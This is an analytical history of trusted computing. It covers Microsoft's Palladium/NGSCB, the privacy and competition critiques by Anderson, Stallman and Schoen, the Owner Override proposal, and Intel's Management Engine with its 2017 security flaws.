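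The engineers also expected some manufacturers to build tamper-resistant machines, especially for companies and governments. The same software could run on these machines, so the owner's physical advantage resulted from cost and could disappear. Schoen, the Electronic Frontier Foundation analyst, made this point in eWeek's *Microsoft to Get More Control of the PC?*, where he said remote control over a computer becomes more worrying as hardware becomes harder to tamper with.

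### Owners who decline

The second decision was to make every new service opt-in. A user could leave NGSCB off, or use sealing without attestation. Software would need the user's specific permission for any operation that revealed the machine's identity, and the nexus would let the user choose which parties received attestations.

This would have prevented a website from checking a computer without its owner's knowledge, though the website could still have turned away everyone who declined the check. Employees might have had no say over a company's machines. In *The Big Secret*, the *Newsweek* article that made Palladium public, Levy (2002) expected some employees to object to the system's ability to log their e-mail and web browsing.

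NGSCB would therefore have been more useful to a film distributor or a bank that wanted to set conditions on its own service than to anyone who wanted to stop owners from running a particular program. Owners could still have run that program in Windows without using the nexus.

### From DVDs to disk encryption

The project began with copy protection. In 1997, Levy reports, Biddle was Microsoft's liaison to DVD drive makers and was looking for a way to ease Hollywood's fear of digital copying. He and two Microsoft researchers, Paul England and John Manferdelli, began working on protected "vaults" inside Windows in time taken from their regular jobs. They soon concluded that protecting films and protecting private data were closely related. Bill Gates told Levy that the company had started with music and then realised that e-mail and documents were "far more interesting domains".

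Critics saw evidence of the original purpose in two Microsoft patents for a "digital rights management operating system". *Microsoft censors Newsweek* (Young, 2002) reports that John DeTreville, one of the inventors, denied that the patents describe Palladium, but another inventor, Butler Lampson, connected them with NGSCB in his curriculum vitae. In any case, copy protection remained one of the intended uses. Levy wrote that Microsoft was offering Palladium to film studios and record labels, and *Microsoft Palladium*, a page by the US privacy organisation EPIC, cites government documents that describe the same use.

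Microsoft formally approved the project in October 2001. In April 2002 it held a first design review with about 37 companies, all under non-disclosure agreements. According to Levy's article, published that June, Palladium would stop viruses, filter out spam and let people write documents that others could read for only a week. A year later, Microsoft said in its FAQ that NGSCB would not by itself stop spam or prevent viruses.

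Intel turned down the idea of Palladium before agreeing to support it, while AMD was keen from the start. According to eWeek's *Palladium Talk Riles OEMs* (2002), leading PC and processor makers objected to Microsoft's suggestion that it had needed to push them into this kind of work.

On 24 January 2003 Microsoft dropped the name Palladium. A project manager denied that Microsoft was trying to escape criticism and said that another company owned the rights to the name.

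Microsoft gave the first public demonstration of NGSCB in May 2003 at WinHEC, its annual conference for hardware makers. The system protected data in memory from an attacker, refused to open a program that someone had altered, and kept a remote-control tool from capturing a chat. Few of the necessary components existed, so Microsoft emulated much of the hardware in software. In an interview published during the conference, Microsoft (2003) said that the nexus had first run in the past year and that customers would be able to test NGSCB in 2004. Developers received an early version in October 2003.

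The original NGSCB protected only programs with a specially written agent. At the next WinHEC, in May 2004, Microsoft announced a redesign that would also protect parts of Windows and existing applications. When one news report claimed that Microsoft had killed the project, the company spent much of a day denying it, as Foley (2004) described in *Microsoft: 'Palladium' Is Still Alive and Kicking*.

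In mid-April 2005, BetaNews' *Longhorn to Feature Next-Gen Security* (2005) reported that NGSCB was still expected to appear in a preview of Longhorn, the version of Windows that became Vista. Later that month, Microsoft officials told IT World Canada that they had postponed all of it except Secure Startup, the disk encryption later called BitLocker. Greg Sullivan, a Microsoft product manager, said the rest "may ultimately be implemented over time". The protected system of nexus and agents never shipped as planned.

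### Why most of it never shipped

In 2008, Biddle blamed negative public perception more than anything else. His view deserves weight because he led the project, but the dates fit it poorly. The hostility began in the summer of 2002, and Microsoft kept investing for almost three more years. Biddle himself reported at WinHEC 2004 that negative reactions had gradually faded after events in 2003. Public hostility may have contributed indirectly by making business customers cautious. In 2003, Biddle told eWeek that customers would not adopt the system if they detected "a whiff of lock-in".

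Reports from the time give better evidence that software developers refused to rewrite their programs. To benefit from the original design, a developer had to move sensitive code into an agent, which could not use the ordinary Windows functions. According to BetaNews, Microsoft admitted at WinHEC 2004 that the idea had not been well received. *Microsoft Modifying Palladium* (Fisher, 2004) likewise attributed the redesign to feedback from partners and potential customers, and reported that Microsoft was trying to make compatible applications easier to write.

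The developers' reluctance was reasonable because so few computers could have run their agents. Will Poole, a Microsoft vice president, had told Levy that the company would have to ship 100 million Palladium machines before it made a difference. Developers had little reason to write agents until those machines existed, and buyers had little reason to pay extra for one until there were agents to run. An analyst quoted in Computerworld's *One month later, Microsoft offers Palladium details* described the buyers' side of this problem in 2002, saying that the system offered consumers nothing they wanted and could not already get.

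Missing hardware made this worse. The 2003 demonstration had to rely on emulation, and in 2004 Microsoft revised the protected keyboard path partly because of its cost. *Longhorn security gets its teeth kicked out* (Sanders, 2005) reported that many PCs Microsoft described as ready for Longhorn could not support even the security technology left in the reduced plan.

Finally, Longhorn was late. Microsoft had already restarted its development once and wanted to release it in 2006. The deadline explains why the company cut an unfinished feature in April 2005, but not why it didn't bring the feature back in a later version of Windows.

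The survival of Secure Startup is consistent with both explanations for the cancellation, practical difficulty and controversy. Secure Startup needed a TPM and suitable firmware, but no new processor mode, graphics hardware or keyboards, and developers did not have to change their programs. It was also the least controversial part, since it protected an owner's files from a thief. EFF, reporting from WinHEC 2005, welcomed this kind of use as traditional security without the features of copy protection.

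Developers' resistance is the best-supported cause of the 2004 redesign. The unfinished redesign and the Vista deadline probably led to the 2005 cut. Public hostility may have contributed to both decisions, but the evidence does not show that it alone stopped the project.

### What later versions of Windows kept

Microsoft reused several of the ideas separately:

| Part of NGSCB | Later Windows features |
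|---|---|
| Sealed storage | BitLocker in Vista; device encryption in Windows 11 Home |
| Isolation | The Hyper-V virtualization system; Device Guard in Windows 10 |
| Attestation | Measured Boot in Windows 8; certificate attestation in Windows 8.1 |

None of these gives ordinary programs the protected path to the keyboard and screen that the bank-transfer example needs. The isolation features most resemble the nexus, because they use virtualization to keep sensitive code out of reach of the main Windows kernel. Windows 11 also requires a TPM 2.0 for installation, which has helped build the large base of suitable machines that NGSCB lacked.

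Attestation changed the most. Palladium's designers left the firmware and Windows out of it because they considered them too large and changeable to trust, whereas Measured Boot records both, starting at power-on. A service that receives the full log can therefore learn which operating system and early-boot drivers the owner is running. A service dealing with a Palladium agent would not have needed to know this.

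## The "treacherous computing" objections and the replies to them

Two recent events had made people suspicious of security hardware before Microsoft announced Palladium. In 1999 Intel gave its processors a serial number that websites could read, and in March 2002 a US senator introduced a bill to require copy-protection technology in almost every digital device. Critics of trusted computing took both as signs of its purpose.

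### The Pentium III serial number

Intel disclosed in January 1999 that each Pentium III would carry an identifying number. In a note for programmers, Intel (1999) explained that the number was 96 bits long and that applications could read it with a standard processor instruction. The top 32 bits gave the type of processor, and the other 64 distinguished one chip from another. Software could switch the number off, and nothing could then switch it on again until the processor restarted. Intel suggested using the number to check memberships, control access to files and track a company's machines, and called it "one building block" for a "trusted, connected PC". Tom's Hardware's *Latest News from AMD and Intel* lists other building blocks that Intel planned for the same year, including a hardware random number generator.

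Privacy groups objected that the processor number would make people easy to follow. Every website would see the same number, whereas a cookie, the small file a website uses to recognise a returning browser, works only for the site that set it. The ACLU's *Privacy Downside to Intel Inside* (1999) includes the civil-liberties group's letter to Intel's chief executive, which raises the concern that websites could capture the number.

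Schneier (1999) argued in *Intel's Processor ID* that the Pentium III's ID number would not prevent fraud or protect digital content either. He compared it to an identity card, which is useful only if a merchant can check that nobody has forged it. The Pentium III did not sign its number, so a dishonest customer's software could send a different one. A TPM signs what it reports, so the merchant can detect such a substitution.

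Three privacy organisations boycotted Intel's Pentium III chip. Intel had first offered a program for turning off the chip's serial number, and then said that users would have to turn it on. According to CNNfn's *Pentium III battle persists* (1999), the boycott's leaders called this deceptive because computer makers chose the setting and Intel had never controlled it.

Intel left the processor serial number out of its next processor. *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000) quotes an unnamed Intel source who said the gains were not enough "to overcome the bad rep it would give us". A week later, Intel officially denied that pressure from privacy groups was the reason and said newer technologies, such as those of the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance (TCPA), would do the job better (*So farewell then, Intel PSN*, The Register, 2000). Microsoft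 told The Register that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had.

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge University, saw the number and the alliance as parts of one continuous plan. In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (Anderson, 2003), he wrote that the number was the first step towards putting a TPM's functions inside the main processor, and that the hostile reaction led Intel to set up the alliance and "seek safety in numbers". Intel's talk of building blocks supports the first claim. The dates fit the second, since the boycott began early in 1999 and the alliance followed in October, but they don't establish Intel's motive.

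### The Hollings bill

U.S. Senator Fritz Hollings introduced the *Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act* on 21 March 2002. It would have given device makers, copyright owners and consumer groups about a year to agree on a security standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have written one. The bill would then have banned selling a new "digital media device" without the standard technology, or knowingly removing the technology from one. Offenders would have faced the penalties of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the 1998 law against breaking copy protection.

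The bill's definition of a digital media device covers "any hardware or software" that reproduces copyrighted works in digital form, so it includes ordinary PCs and word processors. USENIX's *S. 2048*, a conference slide, concluded that open-source media players and general-purpose computers would probably become illegal.

Some of the criticism overstated what the bill contained. Stallman, in *Can You Trust Your Computer?*, listed it among several proposals to make the hardware compulsory and to ban old computers from the internet. The bill contains no such ban and exempts devices that consumers had already bought. It also protects personal copies of television programmes. Any software in the standard must be based on open-source code, though an owner who altered that code in a device would have broken the law.

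The bill doesn't mention TCPA either. Green (2002), a cryptography activist, conceded this in the post *Ross's TCPA paper* but maintained that the bill's drafters had the alliance's technology in mind. Intel's behaviour counts against a joint plan. Anderson (2002) noted in *Trusted Computing Frequently Asked Questions* that Intel opposed the bill while promoting TCPA, and that its chief executive wanted the industry to handle copy protection without a government mandate.

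The bill never became law, and neither did any of that Congress's other bills on digital copy protection, according to *Copyright Law* (Jeweler, 2004), a survey for the Congressional Research Service. By September 2003 another senator was proposing to ban FCC rules of this kind. The failed bill's main legacy in the dispute was the nickname "Fritz chip", which Anderson gave the TPM after the bill's sponsor.

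### Anderson on who gains control

In *Cryptography and Competition Policy*, Anderson argued that if a computer's owner no longer controls it, control goes to whoever runs the surrounding infrastructure, especially the servers that determine which rules applications apply.

Anderson's main worry was competition. In 2003 a law firm could leave Microsoft Office by installing a rival program, training its staff and converting its files. Anderson imagined that five years later the same firm would also need permission from each of a thousand clients before the new program could open their protected documents. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving Office costs the firm $50,000. Microsoft can then charge it almost $50,000 more than a rival would, and the firm still won't save money by switching. If each of the thousand permissions costs $100 to obtain, that margin triples to almost $150,000.

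Printer makers had already been putting chips in ink cartridges since 1996 so that printers could reject refills, and phone makers did the same with batteries. But each company had to design its own lock, and many early ones were easy to get around. Anderson expected trusted computing to give every software company a good ready-made lock. The law often lets competitors take a product apart to make their own compatible, but Anderson wrote that this gives them only "the right to try, not to succeed", and without the keys they would fail.

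Anderson also feared censorship. A media player that takes its rules from a server can download a list of pirated recordings and delete any copies it finds, and a word processor could do the same with documents. He expected the police to ask first for the removal of child pornography. Litigants would follow with libel and copyright claims, and eventually governments would target political writing. The requests could easily expand in this way because a company that has built such a system can no longer tell a court that deletion is impossible.

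Anderson doubted that the music industry would gain much from trusted computing. Weak copy protection already supported subscription services, and he pointed out that pirates could use attestation too. A file-sharing network that admitted only genuine copies of its own program would shut out the fake ones that the industry used to disrupt it.

In the 2002 version of the FAQ, Anderson wrote that the TCPA chip "takes charge" at start-up, executes each stage, and checks hardware and software against lists of approved components and revoked serial numbers. He thought the serial-number check would continue even after an owner turned the system off, so that the US government could shut down Saddam Hussein's PCs. David Safford, an IBM researcher who owned a machine with a TCPA chip, replied in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002) that the chip executes nothing and only responds to requests.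 He added that the specification contained no lists of approved components or revoked serial numbers, and that the owner could disable IBM's chip or unplug it.

Safford was right on these points. In the 2003 version, Anderson described the chip as "a passive monitoring component" and dropped the claim about machines whose owners had turned the chip off. He presented the passive chip as a change of design. He now said that Microsoft's nexus would carry out the checks against lists, although Microsoft said at about the same time that the nexus could not block ordinary software.

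The rest of the rebuttal is less convincing today. Safford considered copy protection "stupid" but thought it no reason to condemn the chip, just as terrorists' use of encryption is no reason to ban encryption. He added that the chip was poorly suited to copy protection because nobody had designed it to resist its owner. IBM had not recorded its chips' endorsement keys, since no customer had asked it to, so an IBM laptop could not have proved to a film company that its TPM was genuine. This was true of one product in 2002, but manufacturers now routinely certify endorsement keys. Anderson's economic argument was also about what software companies would build on the chip. Safford correctly called that argument speculation but did not disprove it.

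Microsoft defended NGSCB as opt-in, and said an application could use it to enforce a policy "agreed to by a user and a provider". There would also be no central authority, because each company would decide which systems to accept. Anderson thought this could make things worse for competitors. The maker of a rival operating system might need approval from many film and music companies in several countries, whereas it could at least sue a single central authority.

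Anderson also did not think that consent would remain free. He compared turning the system off to switching from Windows to Linux, which gave people more freedom but less choice. Many people used Microsoft Word only because everyone else sent them Word files. Suppose an owner would pay $100 a year to keep a home-built operating system and values each of several online services at $30 a year. If one service starts to require an approved system, the owner gives up that service. If four do, keeping the home-built system means losing services worth $120, so the owner gives up the system, even though each service can truthfully call its check voluntary. Schoen heard trusted-computing developers defend the technology as voluntary, and replied that being able to refuse a technology does not mean that people will benefit from it.

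### Stallman on whom the machine obeys

Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, proposed the name "treacherous computing". His essay begins by asking whose orders a computer should follow. He objected that the machine would hold keys its owner could not see, and that programs would use them to subject the owner's work to rules downloaded from elsewhere. In his examples, an employee who received a risky instruction by e-mail would be unable to produce it a month later because the message had expired, and a reporter who received a leaked document would be unable to open it.

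Anderson used similar examples to make a different argument, about harms that competition law could in principle reduce. Stallman thought the particular harms were "no accident", because they followed from the aim of giving whoever made or collected information complete control over how others use it. He accepted that the hardware had good uses, but considered them minor and available by other means.

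This let him answer the comparison with encryption. Someone who decrypts a file encrypted with GPG, a free encryption program, gets an ordinary document that they can copy, forward or print. The system Stallman feared would let the recipient read the file on screen and do nothing else with it. Safford's comparison works when owners use a TPM to protect their own keys, but not when a file restricts the person reading it.

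According to Anderson, Roger Needham, who had directed Microsoft's research in Europe, said that it is sometimes right to constrain the user, for example to stop people from turning back a car's odometer before they sell the car. This is a harder case for Stallman because the buyer has a fair claim to an accurate reading from a device the seller owns. Someone who holds that machines must always obey their owners has to reject that claim or explain why a general-purpose computer is different. The difference is one of degree, since an odometer records one number and a PC holds most of its owner's work and correspondence.

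Stallman also warned that under some versions of the plan, people could not install free operating systems or run free programs. Many readers thought this was how trusted computing worked in general, which Schoen called the most common misconception about the design. Trusted computing isolates programs from one another, and if a harmful program cannot interfere with other programs, there is no security reason to block it. Blocking it would also require somebody to decide which software was bad. IBM researchers had already released free software that let Linux use the chip.

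### Schoen on what outsiders should not know

Schoen accepted most of the hardware Microsoft planned. He thought isolated memory, protected input and output, and sealed storage could help owners, although sealed storage could also add to lock-in. He objected mainly to attestation, because it would let outsiders be certain what software people run.

That uncertainty had protected people. Microsoft's MSN service briefly refused to serve pages to other companies' browsers, and users got around the ban with the same disguise that bank customers used. Samba, a free program, can replace a Windows file server because other machines on the network cannot tell the difference. Instant-messaging companies often tried to shut out rival programs, usually with only temporary success. Schoen noted that such bans may have nothing to do with security, and that a website might insist on a particular program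 only because that program shows advertisements.

He also explained why copy protection depends on attestation. Sealing and isolated memory can protect a film once it reaches the approved program, but the distributor first has to know that it is sending the film to that program. Without attestation, the computer's owner can substitute a version that saves a copy, or run the approved one in an emulator, a simulated computer whose memory the owner can read.

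Uncertainty about what software a device is running can also hurt its owner. For example, an honest player of an online game cannot prove to opponents that they are not using cheating software. Schoen admitted this, and it is the main drawback of his proposed change.

### Owner Override

Under Owner Override, an owner physically at the machine could make it attest to any state they chose, producing a false report with a genuine signature. For example, a customer running Linux could send a bank a report describing a standard Windows laptop. Malware could not do this, because the command would require someone at the machine with the owner's credentials. In Schoen's summary, attestation would still reveal software changes made without the owner's knowledge, but would no longer reveal changes made by the owner.

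Suppose a bank has 1,000 customers. Malware has altered 30 of their machines, another 50 customers have deliberately installed software the bank doesn't accept, and the other 920 machines run software it does accept. With ordinary attestation, the bank turns away 80 customers. With Owner Override, it turns away the 30 with malware and admits the other 970, including the 50 who have sent false reports. It can't pick out those 50 because their reports contain the same values as the other 920 and carry equally valid signatures.

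The same reasoning applies to every rule. Ordinary attestation guarantees that a machine reports the state it is really in, so a service that accepts only certain reports is restricting the machine's real state. Owner Override lets the owner choose what the machine reports, so a machine in any state can satisfy the service. Attestation therefore cannot enforce a rule against an owner who has this power and is willing to use it, whether the rule is petty or one that most people would support. Any design that can enforce even one such rule must deny the owner this power. With Owner Override, services could still use contracts, lawsuits and account bans, and could keep sensitive work on their own computers.

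A company that owns its employees' laptops would hold the credentials for the override, so it could still check those laptops before admitting them to its network. Because the proposal gives the power to whoever owns the machine, a business that wanted to enforce rules on its customers could get around it by renting them computers.

With Owner Override, game companies could no longer exclude cheats, because a cheating player's machine could report an unaltered game. Projects such as SETI@home, which divided a large calculation among volunteers' computers, could use ordinary attestation to trust results from a stranger's machine or to send it confidential data. Owner Override would let a dishonest volunteer falsify those results or read the data. Schoen accepted these losses, arguing that PCs had never offered such abilities, so nobody would be worse off than before. That was a good argument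 in 2003, but it gets weaker as people come to rely on attestation.

The claim that malware detection would survive also needs a qualification. Once the Linux customer starts sending the bank a false Windows record, the bank will keep receiving that record even after malware infects the Linux system. Designers could reduce this problem by tying the false record to one measured state of the Linux system, so that the machine stops sending it if that state changes. A fraudster might also persuade an owner over the telephone to use the override. Both risks grow as more services insist on approved software, because more owners would then use the override routinely.

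In 2002 Bill Arbaugh, whose earlier research had helped inspire TCPA, made the milder proposal of letting owners load their own root certificates. Safford replied that replacing the endorsement key made no sense, because only the original key, which the manufacturer had recorded, could show that the chip was genuine. The same conflict arises here, since a stranger has no reason to trust a key that the owner was free to choose. The Trusted Computing Group never adopted Owner Override, which contradicts its rule that a platform may not misreport its state.

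### What became of the predictions

Anderson wrote that by 2008 the cost of turning trusted computing off might be "simply intolerable", but on PCs it was not. *TPMs and the Linux Kernel* (Korchagin, 2025) described TPMs as common in laptops and servers but still little used. Operating systems rely on them for features such as BitLocker, while third-party programs usually ignore them, partly because TPMs are hard to program. This low use also counts against the defenders, because Safford expected the chip to protect people's private keys from viruses and most applications have never used it for that. Windows 11 has made it harder to do without a TPM, but installing Windows requires only that a TPM be present, not that the owner attest to anyone.

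All three critics expected trusted computing to bring stronger copy protection to the PC. They were right that film companies would get a part of the PC that its owner cannot read, but it is in the graphics processor, not the TPM they had focused on. The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, has claimed that most major streaming services use the TPM to decrypt their films. Garrett (2025) disputes this in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM*. A TPM is far too slow to decrypt video, and the better-protected streams rely on the graphics processor.

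Attestation has also reached games, as both Anderson and Schoen foresaw. According to *Yes for DRM* (excors, 2025), a reader's comment on the Linux news site LWN, the game Valorant uses TPM attestation to some extent, mainly to recognise the machines of banned players, who can get back in by fitting a new TPM chip.

Their other predictions had mixed results:

| Prediction | Made by | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
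| The TPM's functions will move into the main processor | Anderson | Right. Many PCs now have a firmware TPM. |
| Companies will send documents that expire or that recipients cannot forward | Anderson, Stallman | Partly right. Windows Server 2003 already offered this, but in software. |
| Word files will be unreadable in rival programs | Anderson, Stallman | Wrong. Word now uses a published format that rivals can open. |
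| Windows will shut out Samba | Schoen | Wrong. Samba still exchanges files with Windows. |
| Authorities will have banned documents deleted from PCs everywhere | Anderson, Stallman | Wrong so far. No such system uses the TPM. |
| Owners will be unable to install free operating systems | Stallman | Wrong for most PCs, right for many phones and other devices. |
| Services will turn away people with unapproved software | Schoen | Mostly wrong for websites on PCs, right for some banking apps on phones. |

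Some predictions may have failed because people acted on them. The unnamed Intel source said the company dropped the serial number because of bad publicity. The evidence is weaker for NGSCB, since developers' reluctance and missing hardware explain much of its cancellation.

Stallman has reassessed his own warning twice. In a postscript dated 2015, he judged that the TPM had been "a total failure" as a way of verifying copy protection, that it was being used only for innocent purposes, and that the TPMs then available for PCs were "not dangerous". He added that other hardware was already preventing owners from changing the software on phones, cars and televisions, and that a later attempt at attestation might succeed. This was a fair reading of the facts, but it is hard to reconcile with his claim that the harm lies in the goal, because the TPM had not changed and he was now judging it by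 how people used it.

In 2022 Stallman reversed his verdict, writing that TPM 2.0 "really does support remote attestation" and that the threat had become "terrifyingly real". His evidence was Google's check for official versions of Android, which prevents some banking apps from running on GrapheneOS, a modified version. That example supports the warning about attestation, but it concerns phones, which do not use a TPM for the check. On PCs, the older TPM 1.2 could already sign quotes, but by 2022 far more PCs had a TPM with a certified key, so a service that demanded attestations could expect many of its customers to be able to provide them.

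## Intel's Management Engine and Microsoft's Pluton

Many PCs with a certified TPM key have no TPM chip. On an Intel machine, the TPM may be a program running on the Management Engine, a second computer inside the chipset. On some newer PCs, it runs on Pluton, a security processor that Microsoft designed. A TPM answers commands and cannot stop other software from running, but the Management Engine starts before the main processor and can keep the machine from starting.

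### A second computer in the chipset

Nearly every Intel chipset since 2008 has contained a Management Engine. Intel now calls it the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), but the older name is still common. *Intel Converged Security and Management Engine (Intel CSME) Security* (Gehler, Hasarfaty and colleagues, 2022) is Intel's own account of the engine's design.

The engine is part of the platform controller hub, the chip that connects the main processor to disks, USB ports and other devices. The engine has its own 32-bit processor based on the Intel 486, a PC processor from 1989, along with up to about two megabytes of private memory and its own encryption hardware. Its operating system follows the design of Minix, a small system originally written for teaching.

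Windows and Linux cannot read the engine's private memory and can only exchange messages with it. The engine has more access to the rest of the computer. Gehler and colleagues mention "a limited number of interfaces", including the wired and wireless network. EFF says the engine has direct access to the computer's main memory, screen, keyboard and network. In an early demonstration that supports EFF on this point, the researcher Patrick Stewin used a program running inside the engine on an older chipset to record what the user typed.

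The private memory is too small for all the engine's software, so the BIOS sets aside part of the PC's main memory for the engine, between 8 and 32 megabytes on one generation of chips. The engine encrypts everything it stores there because its designers did not want to rely on the BIOS.

An owner cannot simply remove the engine, because the PC needs it to start. Before the main processor starts, the engine sets the chipset's clocks and loads a firmware patch for the power controller. Without a proper patch, the system can't boot. The engine can also keep running after the owner shuts the PC down, as long as the motherboard has power.

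Intel signs the engine's firmware. The first code the engine runs, which nobody can change after manufacture, contains a hash of Intel's public key and rejects firmware without a matching signature. The owner therefore can't replace the firmware with their own.

Intel also had to deal with a problem that Palladium's designers had faced. New firmware must be able to read data that the old firmware encrypted, but old firmware with a known flaw must not be able to read what the new firmware encrypts. On Alder Lake, a generation of chips from 2021, each firmware release has a security version number v between 1 and 64. The first code calculates a key for that version by applying a one-way function F repeatedly to a root secret:

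K_v = F^(65−v)(secret)

Version 3 firmware gets a key produced by applying F 62 times. It can apply F once more to get the key for version 2, and again to get the key for version 1. Version 2 firmware would have to reverse F to get the key for version 3, and nobody knows a practical way to do that.

### Active Management Technology

People often confuse the Management Engine with Active Management Technology (AMT), a remote-administration product that runs on it. Intel sells AMT for business PCs under its vPro brand. A home PC normally has the engine but not AMT, and the same was true of Apple's Intel-based Macs.

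With AMT, a company's IT department can turn a PC on or off over the network, see its screen, use its keyboard and mouse, and start it from a disk image stored elsewhere. None of this depends on Windows, so a technician can repair a machine that no longer starts. AMT can respond to commands even when the PC is off, as long as the PC is connected to power and a network.

Someone first has to set up AMT, a step Intel calls provisioning. According to EFF, PC makers commonly shipped AMT enabled but not provisioned, and in that state it did not respond to the network. Once provisioned, AMT gives a company a great deal of control over what employees can do on its laptops.

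### Boot Guard, the firmware TPM and protected video

Secure Boot relies on the PC's firmware to check the operating system's loader, so it does not help if someone has replaced the firmware. Intel's Boot Guard checks the firmware itself. Before selling a PC, the manufacturer can record a hash of its public key in the chipset's fuses, components that can be set only once. At start-up, the hardware checks the first part of the firmware against that key, and each module then checks the next.

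This protects an owner from malware that rewrites the firmware. It also stops an owner from installing open-source firmware unless the manufacturer signs it. On most PCs the owner can turn Secure Boot off, but nobody can reset the fuses. The PC maker decides whether to use Boot Guard.

The engine also runs Intel's firmware TPM, called Platform Trust Technology. Like other firmware TPMs, it has no exposed connection on the motherboard, which Intel still advertised as an advantage in 2026. But its secrets are only as safe as the engine.

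For many years the engine could also prove that it was genuine without identifying the PC. Intel's method, Enhanced Privacy ID, resembled direct anonymous attestation. A group of chips shared one public key, and each chip had its own private key. If someone extracted a private key, Intel could revoke that key or the whole group. Intel could also revoke a chip without knowing its private key, by listing a signature the chip had made. In newer versions of the engine, the chip instead issues certificates to its own firmware.

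Copy protection is one of the main uses of these credentials. A video player on the main processor passes film licences to the engine, which handles them where the owner cannot see the keys. The graphics processor does most of the video processing. The PC maker installs some of the keys in the factory, and a licence server supplies others later.

Gehler and colleagues explain that when somebody finds a serious flaw in the engine, Intel releases new firmware, and updated machines get new keys. Intel eventually revokes the old keys, and content providers can then stop streaming to machines without the update. An owner could therefore lose access to films because the PC maker never delivered the update.

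Another product, Anti-Theft Technology, was a subscription service that let owners or their employers lock a missing laptop so that it would no longer start. The laptop could also lock itself if it failed to check in on schedule, so a thief could not avoid the lock for long by keeping it offline. The lock worked whether or not the laptop had been stolen, and it served owners because they, or someone acting for them, controlled the account. Intel discontinued the product in 2015.

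### The flaws of 2017

On 1 May 2017, Intel disclosed a flaw that let an attacker get past AMT's password. Intel's advisory SA-00075 (2017) rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10 when exploited over a network. The flaw affected firmware versions 6.0 to 11.6, which Intel supplied with the first seven generations of its Core processors. It had gone unnoticed for seven years, according to Techdirt's *Recent Intel Chipsets Have A Built-In Hidden Computer*.

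An attacker on the network could take over only machines with AMT already provisioned, but the flaw also let an ordinary user of some Windows PCs provision AMT without permission. It did not affect PCs with Intel's consumer firmware.

A successful attacker could control the PC as an IT department could, using its screen and keyboard or installing another operating system, though EFF noted that they could not read its memory directly. EFF also warned companies that finding AMT turned off should not reassure them, since an attacker might have turned it off after finishing. CVE Find's *CVE-2017-5689* shows that the flaw is in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

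Intel wrote corrected firmware, but most owners had to get it from the company that made their PC. Intel's advisory links to the update pages of HP, Lenovo, Dell and other manufacturers, and the US government's alert (CISA, 2017) gave the same advice. For machines whose makers had not released an update, Intel published instructions for reducing the risk.

A second disclosure followed on 20 November. Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of the Moscow security company Positive Technologies had reported flaws in the engine itself, and Intel then reviewed its firmware and found more. Intel's advisory SA-00086 (2017) covers firmware versions 6 to 11 and the first eight generations of Core processors. In versions 6 to 10, the flaws were in AMT and related business products and did not affect consumer PCs. The worst flaws were in the engine's core and affected consumer PCs too, but they were only in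 version 11, which came with the sixth generation in 2015.

An attacker who exploited those flaws could run code that neither the user nor the operating system could see, and could impersonate the engine, which Intel said would affect the validity of attestations. Most of the attacks were hard to carry out remotely. According to Intel's support page, the attacker had to connect equipment to the chip that stored the firmware if the PC maker had locked that storage as Intel recommended. Otherwise, malware that controlled the core of the operating system was enough. One of the AMT flaws could be exploited over a network, but only by someone who already had an administrator's credentials.

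The May flaw was therefore more dangerous for most users. The November flaws matter more to an outside party that relies on a PC's reports, because exploiting them requires physical access, which the PC's owner has.

Intel could not issue one update for everyone because PC makers had customised the firmware. It planned no fix for versions 6 and 7, which it no longer supported. A full repair required new keys as well as new firmware. Someone with access to the storage chip could reinstall the old firmware and exploit it again. In the next version of the engine, Intel added fuses that record the lowest acceptable security version. If the PC maker enables this protection, the machine will not start with older firmware.

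From 2018, Intel bundled the engine's updates into regular releases, but many PCs still ran old versions. Eclypsium's *Firmware Security Realizations* reports a scan of more than 100 machines in which the engine was one of the most common sources of critical vulnerabilities. Eclypsium sells firmware security products, and its scan was too small to give a reliable rate for all PCs. Still, Intel (2025) advised owners of chipsets from that period to check their firmware versions and referred them to the 2017 advisory.

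### The suspicion of a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, usually put there deliberately. People have suspected the Management Engine of being one because its code is secret, it has network access and it runs beneath the operating system. In May 2017, EFF made the more limited complaint that owners can neither inspect the engine's code nor remove the parts they do not want. It argued that flaws are inevitable in any software, and that this software runs where defenders cannot see an attack. Other critics, including the developers of the free firmware Libreboot, called the engine itself a backdoor. Intel denied putting backdoors in its products and said its critics were misinformed.

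The evidence for EFF's complaint is strong. For years, the AMT flaw gave attackers much of the access that a deliberate backdoor would have, and owners could do little about it until their PC makers acted. The evidence that anyone intended a backdoor is much weaker. In August 2017, The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* reported that Positive Technologies had found an undocumented setting that disabled most of the engine. The setting's name referred to the High Assurance Platform, a security programme of the US National Security Agency.

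Intel confirmed that it had added the setting at the request of PC makers whose customer was evaluating the programme. It said the setting had received only limited testing and that Intel did not officially support it. Positive Technologies considered the request typical of government customers, and an agency with secrets to protect would want to turn off unnecessary code on any computer, though some readers took the setting as a sign that the government knew of a backdoor and wanted its own machines free of it.

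In Intel's favour, researchers have been reverse-engineering the engine's firmware for more than a decade, and nobody has published evidence of a deliberate backdoor. The flaws they found look like ordinary programming mistakes, such as failing to check that data fits into the space reserved for it. Gehler and colleagues also mention external audits and independent code reviews. Outsiders cannot repeat those reviews without the code, so a failure to find a backdoor is weaker evidence here than it would be for open-source software. A review of today's firmware also cannot cover an update that Intel might sign later, whether by choice or under a government order.

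EFF asked Intel for documentation of the engine's modules, a way to audit its code, and a supported way to disable it or replace its firmware with a minimal version. Intel has since published a good deal about the design, including the paper by Gehler and colleagues, but it has kept the code closed and still offers no supported way to disable the engine.

A few vendors sell PCs with most of the engine disabled. Purism and System76, which make Linux computers, announced this in 2017, and the German company Tuxedo Computers added an option for it in 2018. Dell offered the same option on custom orders for military, government and intelligence agencies. In all of them, the engine still has to run briefly at start-up, and the known ways of disabling it did not protect against the flaws that Intel disclosed in November 2017.

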